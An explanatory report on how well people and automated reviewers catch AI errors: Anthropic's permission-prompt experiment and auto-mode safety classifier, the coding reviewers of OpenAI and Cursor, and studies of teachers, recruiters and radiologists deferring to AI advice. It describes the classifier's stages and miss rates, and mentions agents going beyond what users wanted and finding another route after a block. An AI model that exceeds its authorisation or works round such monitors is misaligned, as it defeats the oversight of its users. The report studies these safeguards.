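Anthropic tested permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

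The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The full breakdown follows from these numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
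| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. This assumes that the testers would have behaved the same way if a classifier had also been checking the commands.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but some of it may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't report whether the experimenters randomized the planted command's position. If they didn't, people who clicked quickly from the start may be overrepresented in the sessions that reached 50 prompts.

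Fatigue is the smaller part of the problem. Testers already missed about 83% of the commands early in a session, so shorter sessions or regular breaks would leave most of the errors in place. The experiment can't separate the other possible causes, such as habits from earlier work, trust in the agent, or trouble reading commands.

The testers also had little reason to care about the outcome, since they weren't working on their own projects and losing a file in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. People guarding their own work might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It isn't clear which effect was stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the catch rate in ordinary use. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% on commands of this kind is too large for these effects to explain all of it.

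### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

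Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, auto mode doesn't support some older Claude models, so manual sessions may have used them more. People might also prefer manual approval for risky work.

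The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions is flagged in each mode. Suppose that the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Out of 10,000 manual sessions, 100 would be flagged and about 6 of those would contain serious harm. Out of 10,000 auto mode sessions, 300 would be flagged and about 7 of those would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse per session, despite its lower percentage. The real flagging rates could just as well favour auto mode.

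### What the classifier blocks by mistake

The classifier's 89% means little without a false alarm rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the experiment's ordinary commands the classifier would have blocked, or how many the testers refused.

The engineering post from March 2026 gives figures for an earlier version of the classifier. On 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at Anthropic, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

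The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the added risk in return for fewer interruptions.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous. At a catch rate of 89% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would stop about 9 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. People with the testers' catch rate would stop one or two of the dangerous commands. If they also refused 3% of all commands, as Claude Code users do, nearly all of the 300 commands they refused would be harmless. These refusals aren't necessarily mistakes, since a user may prefer another approach. The calculation combines figures from different tests and versions,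 so the comparison is rough.

Forty false alarms for nine real catches can be a reasonable trade because a missed command could destroy a database, while a false alarm, by Anthropic's account, leads to a single retry. After a block, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) may not intend to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier can't determine what the user meant, but Claude could ask. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so users get fewer of these as well as fewer permission prompts.

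### The new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had chosen another setting. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit code within the project without review, and a classifier checks most other actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

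Anthropic has a commercial interest in this change. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and long unattended sessions make its models more useful. It designed the comparison and selected the results to publish, although an outside vendor ran the sessions with testers. The finding that people are poor at approving commands is consistent with decades of research on automation bias, but the claim that auto mode is safer overall depends more heavily on Anthropic's own tests.

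The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made a similar distinction in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted that the classifier was better than asking people to approve each action, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm, a protection that doesn't depend on a person or an AI noticing a bad command.

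Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The experiment gives little support for this advice, because even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but it doesn't contradict the advice. An engineer who checks two commands a week on a familiar live database has more knowledge and more to lose than a tester on the sixtieth prompt of the day. The engineer would probably catch more, but the experiment didn't test such engineers.

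OpenAI and Cursor have made similar changes for similar reasons. OpenAI's Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area, but needs approval to do anything outside it. In an illustration that Trębacz and colleagues based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. An automated reviewer denied seven of them. Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. The reviewer also stopped 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the feature changes who reviews an action but doesn't expand what the agent may do.

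Cursor turns on automated review by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. The companies' figures come from different tests, so they can't show whose reviewer is best.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users reject plans far more often than commands (39% versus 3%), but this doesn't show that they are better at finding errors in plans. Plans may be wrong more often, or at least differ more often from what the user wanted. People who choose plan mode may also be people who intend to review carefully.

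The available replies also affect what counts as a rejection. Users choose "No, keep planning" to ask for a revision, so a developer who likes three steps and wants to change the fourth may count as rejecting the plan. Refusing a command is a stronger objection and interrupts work already under way.

Anthropic's explanation is that users most want to exercise judgement over overall strategy. This is plausible, because judging a plan draws on something the user knows better than the AI. The developer in the example knows whether customers will tolerate an order list that is five minutes old, but may not know what the Python script does.

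Plans also give users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared approval screens and found that plans and displays of edited code were the most informative, while the common prompt with a raw command on one line was the least. Users also see far fewer plans, so they have less chance to get tired of them. All of these explanations are conjecture until someone varies one factor at a time, for example by showing users the same action as a raw command and as a description of its effects.

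Companies seem to agree that people should review plans. In xAI's coding agent, plan review stays on even when the user has set all commands to run automatically. A company could test whether reviewers catch errors by planting a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic did with commands. But even a reviewer who caught every such step would miss errors that arise later. For example, a plan to delete the old cache folder may be sound, but the command that carries it out may name the wrong folder.

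## Professionals checking wrong grades and biased recommendations

Some of the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment may not have understood what the commands would do. Teachers checking schoolwork in their own subject should have less trouble spotting an error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answer with a wrong score and asked what grade it deserved. A checklist marked each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect, so teachers could quickly work out the right score.

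### A wrong grade in plain sight

The suggested score was always 5 out of 10. About half of the teachers saw a checklist with four correct parts and one incorrect, so the work deserved an 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw one correct part and four incorrect, so the work deserved a 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Within each group, the experimenters told roughly half of the teachers that a colleague had given the score and told the rest that an AI grading system had.

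Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the right one:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised the harsh 5 to a 7 had a gap of 1. These are the averages:

| Suggested score | Fair grade | Gap when a colleague gave the score | Gap when an AI gave the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
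| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the score was too harsh, teachers stayed closer to it if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The difference in the table is 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other traits, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points, which is 22% of the gap when teachers thought the score came from a colleague.

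When the score was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference, but this estimate is imprecise. The label could plausibly have reduced the gap by as much as 0.6 points or increased it by as much as 0.4, a range that includes the effect found for harsh scores. A combined analysis, however, did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient scores.

The amount of error left in the teachers' grades matters more than who supposedly gave the suggested scores. About half of the original error remained when the suggested score was too harsh, whoever had supposedly given it. When the score was too lenient, more than 60% remained. No group graded the work without a suggested score, so it's unclear how much of the remaining error came from the suggested 5 and how much from the teachers' own habits, such as a reluctance to give anyone a 2.

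#### Why teachers deferred to a grader they distrusted

After grading, the teachers rated the source of the score on ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and on how well they understood its reasoning. They generally rated the AI lower than the colleague. Megalokonomou calls this mismatch between opinion and behaviour the most surprising result (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

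Her explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence but don't give a lenient AI the same credit. In the statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh scores, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These percentages come from separate calculations and overlap, so they can't be added.

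This explanation is less well supported than the main result. The paper reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI even when the score was harsh, but its analysis of the 73% assumes that the AI label raised perceived ability. The teachers also rated the graders after choosing a grade, so some may have rated them in a way that justified their choice.

In written comments, teachers doubted that an AI grader could take into account a student's illness, learning difficulties or abusive family. About three quarters of the comments expressing reservations raised moral concerns like these. Such concerns are reasonable, but they give a teacher no particular reason to check whether four correct answers out of five should earn a 5.

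The AI label had the largest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap. Still, familiarity with technology did not appear to make teachers better at catching the AI's mistake.

### Bias that no single decision reveals

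A discriminatory recommendation may not look wrong on its own, unlike a score of 5 for work that deserves an 8. If a bank's AI recommends a man for a loan over an equally qualified woman, the loan officer sees two good applicants and a defensible choice. The bias becomes visible only when someone counts several hundred such choices and finds that the AI recommended the man in most of them.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct this kind of bias (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In their experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. The researchers compared a "generic" AI, which discriminated, with one programmed to be fair, and also looked at decisions made without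 AI.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. We would expect this result if their catch rate in the earlier formula was no higher than their false override rate. Such review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

The choice of AI did affect the outcome. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias but no less nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

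#### How overrides bring prejudice back in

The power to override lets a reviewer add bias to fair recommendations. Suppose 100 local and 100 foreign applicants are equally qualified, and a fair AI recommends approving 50 of each. A loan officer who slightly prefers locals makes these changes:

| | Local applicants | Foreign applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the AI | 50 | 50 |
| Recommended, but rejected by the officer | 2 | 10 |
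| Not recommended, but approved by the officer | 10 | 2 |
| Final approvals | 58 | 42 |

The officer overrides only 24 of 200 recommendations, or 12%, and could probably give a reason for each one. But the overrides leave 58% of locals and 42% of foreigners approved, even though the system's recommendations were fair. These numbers are invented. The Joint Research Centre's results are consistent with this explanation for why nationality bias persisted, but don't prove it.

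An unprejudiced officer who can't see the AI's bias won't remove much of it either. If a biased AI recommends 60 locals and 40 foreigners, and the officer reverses 12% of its recommendations at random, the officer will approve about 58 locals and 42 foreigners. To correct the bias, the officer would have to know which group the AI is biased against and reverse the right decisions.

The researchers also interviewed some participants and, according to the European Commission, had them replay the experiment while thinking aloud. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, participants put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Such guidance would be more specific than the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

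EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring decisions made with AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test these measures, but they suit the problem because a record of many decisions can reveal a bias that a reviewer can't see in a single decision.

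### How closely people mirror a biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the University of Washington hiring study, varied the strength and direction of the AI's bias. The researchers recruited 528 people online in the United States to choose job candidates for interview. The 16 jobs ranged from nurse practitioner and sales engineer to housekeeper and usher.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates. Four candidates were equally qualified: two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Their names and membership of student and heritage groups indicated their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore picked either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or the reverse.

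Each participant did this four times, first without AI recommendations and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones. The neutral recommendations were for one white and one non-white candidate, and the severely biased ones were for both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Wilson and colleagues simulated the recommendations, but based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked such résumés. They also tested bias in favour of non-white candidates.

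The table compares how often the AI favoured white candidates with an estimate of how often participants did. The AI percentages for moderate bias are averages across the racial comparisons.

| AI recommendations | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
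| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias, with no statistically significant difference. When the bias was severe, they resisted slightly but still followed it in roughly 85% to 90% of cases.

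Severe bias was easier to notice, because a single screen showed the AI recommending both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Moderate bias was practically impossible to notice, because each participant saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations. Someone who reviews hundreds of applications might eventually spot the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show how many people would.

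Participants also gave up very little by following the AI, because the four qualified candidates were equally good. The recommendation worked as a tiebreaker, and no individual choice was a mistake. People might resist more if the AI passed over a clearly better candidate. But employers often have to choose between similarly qualified candidates, and a bias that only breaks ties can still exclude many people.

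A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who considered its recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by only about 4 percentage points on average when a severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by about 49 points when an equally severe bias went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise familiar kinds of bias more easily. The analysis was exploratory, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

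#### A test of people's own associations

Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates, and the others took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed indicates how strongly they associate two ideas, such as white people and high status. Companies sometimes use such tests in bias training.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% among people who took the test first, though the paper's evidence for this is tentative. For high-paid jobs, people who had taken the test were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates. For low-paid jobs, they were about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons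 were.

The test also seems to have changed how people responded to stereotypes about jobs rather than how readily they followed the AI, since the significant interaction was between the timing of the test and the status of the job and did not involve the AI's recommendations. Companies therefore have little reason yet to rely on this test to help recruiters catch a biased AI. Wilson and colleagues' data more strongly support their other suggestion, making the AI itself less biased, because participants who saw neutral recommendations chose fairly.

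### Making a correction harder

A company can also change what it asks reviewers to do. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment with 2,784 people in which extra effort led to fewer corrections. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had extracted the right greenhouse gas figure. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its answers.

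Each participant checked ten tables. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, to see whether first impressions lasted. They also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. They measured performance on the remaining seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were correct.

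Neither the first three figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference, but having to enter the right figure led people to mark fewer figures as incorrect. As a result, they missed more of the AI's errors. They also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, perhaps because some of them looked for the right number and found that the AI already had it. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the group that only had to mark errors, and a more detailed analysis found no difference.

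The extra effort therefore lowered both the catch rate and the false override rate. Suppose it lowered the catch rate by 3 percentage points and the false override rate by 4. With four wrong figures for every three correct ones, the two effects would cancel out. If only 10% of the figures were wrong, the same changes would let through 0.3 more errors per 100 figures but prevent 3.6 false overrides. A small obstacle to making changes could then improve the result, unless missed errors are much more harmful than false overrides.

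Participants' attitudes toward AI were the strongest predictor of performance, though the researchers had measured these attitudes, a week earlier, for fewer than half of the participants. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. The test favoured sceptics because more than half of the AI's answers were wrong, so they might lose their advantage with a system that is usually right.

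The kind of error mattered much more than any of these conditions:

| Error in the AI's figure | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Most people caught errors that only required comparing two numbers, but most missed errors that required applying the rules, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Teaching reviewers the rules may therefore help them catch more errors than offering them a small bonus would.

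### Cadets and civilians

Training may also help in other ways. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians in nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The experimenters told participants whether the AI or analyst had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

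Kahn and colleagues compared errors only in the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only rounds in which the AI was wrong were counted, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

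The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public's answers. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible in general, but it couldn't help the cadets here because both kinds of source were equally likely to be right.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets had more background in AI and were better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores, but not for every difference between cadets and civilians. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT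 had made AI far more familiar.

#### Were the cadets any readier to accept good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

Those figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. People who had already given the right answer seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. About half of the recommendations were correct, so if people rejected correct advice in 45% of all rounds, they rejected roughly 90% of the correct recommendations. Many of the recorded rejections were probably cases where the person already agreed with the advice, especially among the cadets, who were often right to begin with. The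 study is therefore good evidence that the cadets followed bad advice less often, but weak evidence about how they treated good advice.

### Planted errors and missing consequences

In several of these experiments, the researchers planted errors far more often than most working systems make them. The errors affected every score in the Greek experiment, more than half of the measured figures in the annotation task, and about half of the recommendations to the cadets. Rare errors are easier to miss, so reviewers of a more accurate system may catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did.

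The cases were also hypothetical. No student received the teachers' grades, and the job candidates in the Washington study didn't exist. A teacher who knows the student might look harder at a low score. The Greek teachers graded one exercise each, with €0.50 donated to charity per completed survey, and the cadets earned a small amount of course credit regardless of how well they did. Rewarding accuracy had no effect in the annotation experiment, but the reward was only a slim chance of winning £0.75, a much weaker incentive than being responsible for someone's education or job.

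Real consequences don't necessarily make reviewers more independent, either. An employee who wrongly overrides the AI may have to explain the decision, while one who follows it can blame the system. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, even though no real loan or job was at stake. Records of real overrides, such as those by judges and child-welfare screeners, reflect these pressures, but they rarely include a right answer to check the decisions against.

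## Doctors reading scans with AI

Breast screening allows a stronger test of human review than these hypothetical cases, because the patients are real and many of the cancers a reader misses are found within a few years. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), Swedish researchers compared two ways of reading mammograms (breast X-rays) in about 106,000 women.

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram and recall the woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading without missing more cancers.

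### How MASAI worked

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. Software randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI.
2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two.
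4. The radiologist saw the score and read the scan. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist then switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or referred the scan to a meeting of two radiologists. For the riskiest 1% of scans, the instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the better readers were unlikely to end up reading mostly for one group.

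Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Someone who knows that cancer is very rare among the scans on a list should require stronger evidence before recalling a woman, and someone reading high-risk scans should require less. The first 80,000 women show how much the frequency of cancer varied in the AI group:

| AI score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer |
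|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last screening.

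| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women, 76 of whom were diagnosed with cancer. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist does 50 readings an hour, and at that speed the AI group's radiologists saved nearly 1,000 hours.

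The result for interval cancers is less clear. ecancer reports 12% fewer cancer diagnoses in the following years with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. MASAI's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had nearly the same number of tumours. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found later, for example at the next screening, or would never have caused harm.

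Detecting more cancers is valuable when it finds dangerous tumours two years early, but it can also lead to damaging treatment of harmless ones. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, but the number of lowest-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100. Results from later screening rounds should show how much of the gain was early detection.

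In the trial, sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The real gap may be larger, because the group screened without AI probably had more undiscovered cancers, which its figure leaves out. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

#### What the radiologists contributed

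The radiologists cleared most of the women whose scans the AI rated highest risk. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI placed 490 scans in its highest-risk category. The radiologists recalled 189 of those women, and 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have raised total recalls in the AI group by about a third. These figures don't show how many of the 301 women who were cleared were later found to have cancer.

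One radiologist had to read about 5,000 low-risk scans to find each cancer, and people are bad at watching for such rare events. A further trial, summarised by the Institut national du cancer, left those scans to the AI. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%, but recalls also rose by 14.8%, which was more than the trial allowed.

MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own decisions. It also can't separate the effects of the score, the marks and the second reading. All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A larger trial launched in England in November 2026 is set to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

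### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

MASAI measured the overall result, which could be good even if the AI sometimes misled the radiologists. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues isolated those cases by giving 27 radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions.

The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. They believed that an AI was suggesting the category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

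The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The last column is calculated from the other two percentages.

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

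Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. The most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced group, but they still missed over half of them.

The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. Someone who accepted every one would have beaten the two less experienced groups and nearly matched the most experienced. The radiologists caught 20% to 46% of the wrong suggestions but also changed 18% to 20% of the correct ones. A wrong category doesn't always matter to the patient, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

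The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how they would have done alone. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder to read than others.

#### A comparison with unaided reading

In a 2026 pilot study from the University of Nottingham, ten readers read a set of mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

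On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The extra misses were errors of omission. An eye tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI, 0.44 compared with 0.47 without it. That change seems too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it.

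On 14 healthy cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. This may be because the system showed a score with each mark, and a low score reassured readers about something they would have found suspicious on their own. In one healthy case, the AI's three marks had scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two.

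The study was small and the readers always reviewed the scans without AI first, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern is real, a missed cancer is the more dangerous kind of AI error, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to check.

### How both results can hold

The experiments and MASAI are compatible because the effect of AI on a screening programme depends on how often the AI is wrong. The table shows how much better readers would have to do on the cancers the AI flags to make up for those it misses, assuming that the drop of 32 percentage points in the Nottingham study also applied in ordinary screening.

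| Cancers the AI misses, out of 100 | Additional cancers readers miss | Improvement needed on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 percentage points |
| 35 (as in the Nottingham test) | 11.2 | 17.2 percentage points |

The first improvement is easy to imagine, but the second would be difficult. Test sets with so many AI errors are therefore a poor guide to a real system's overall benefit.

The AI used in MASAI could also flag cancers that people miss. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies found that it gave its highest score to 45% of interval cancers, based on scans that radiologists had already cleared. Because of these cases, radiologists could gain more than they lose by using the AI.

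MASAI's procedure may also have helped. Radiologists looked at each scan before turning on the AI's marks, and two radiologists still read the highest-risk scans. But the radiologists saw the AI's risk score from the start, so their first look was not independent of the AI. The trial didn't vary any of these features, so it can't show which protected patients.

A good overall result therefore doesn't mean that radiologists catch the AI's errors. Some of the 82 or so women with interval cancers in the AI group may have had a tumour that a radiologist would have noticed without a reassuring score from the AI, while other women benefited because the AI marked theirs. MASAI measured the net effect of these harms and benefits.

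### Why good predictions may not help

A useful prediction helps only if the doctor gives it the right weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this with professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked.

Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the predictions' lack of benefit to two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence.

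Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows what each mistake does. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after = odds before × strength of the doctor's evidence × strength of the AI's evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear in a patient with the disease than in one without. The formula is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, apart from their shared link to the disease.

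Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow with a strength of 4, meaning it multiplies the odds by 4, and the AI's prediction has the same strength. If the two are independent, the odds become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and adds nothing new, the correct odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. A radiologist who treats them as independent in that case counts the shadow twice and becomes far too confident.

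Now suppose that the radiologist sees nothing informative, while the AI's prediction has a strength of 9. The odds should rise to 9 to 9, or 50%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as if its strength were only 3 arrives at 3 to 9, or 25%, and may send home a patient who needs another test. (The numbers in both examples are invented.)

When the AI's prediction suggests disease, double counting and underweighting push the doctor's judgment in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Double counting does the most harm when the doctor and the AI rely on the same evidence, and underweighting when the AI has found something the doctor missed.

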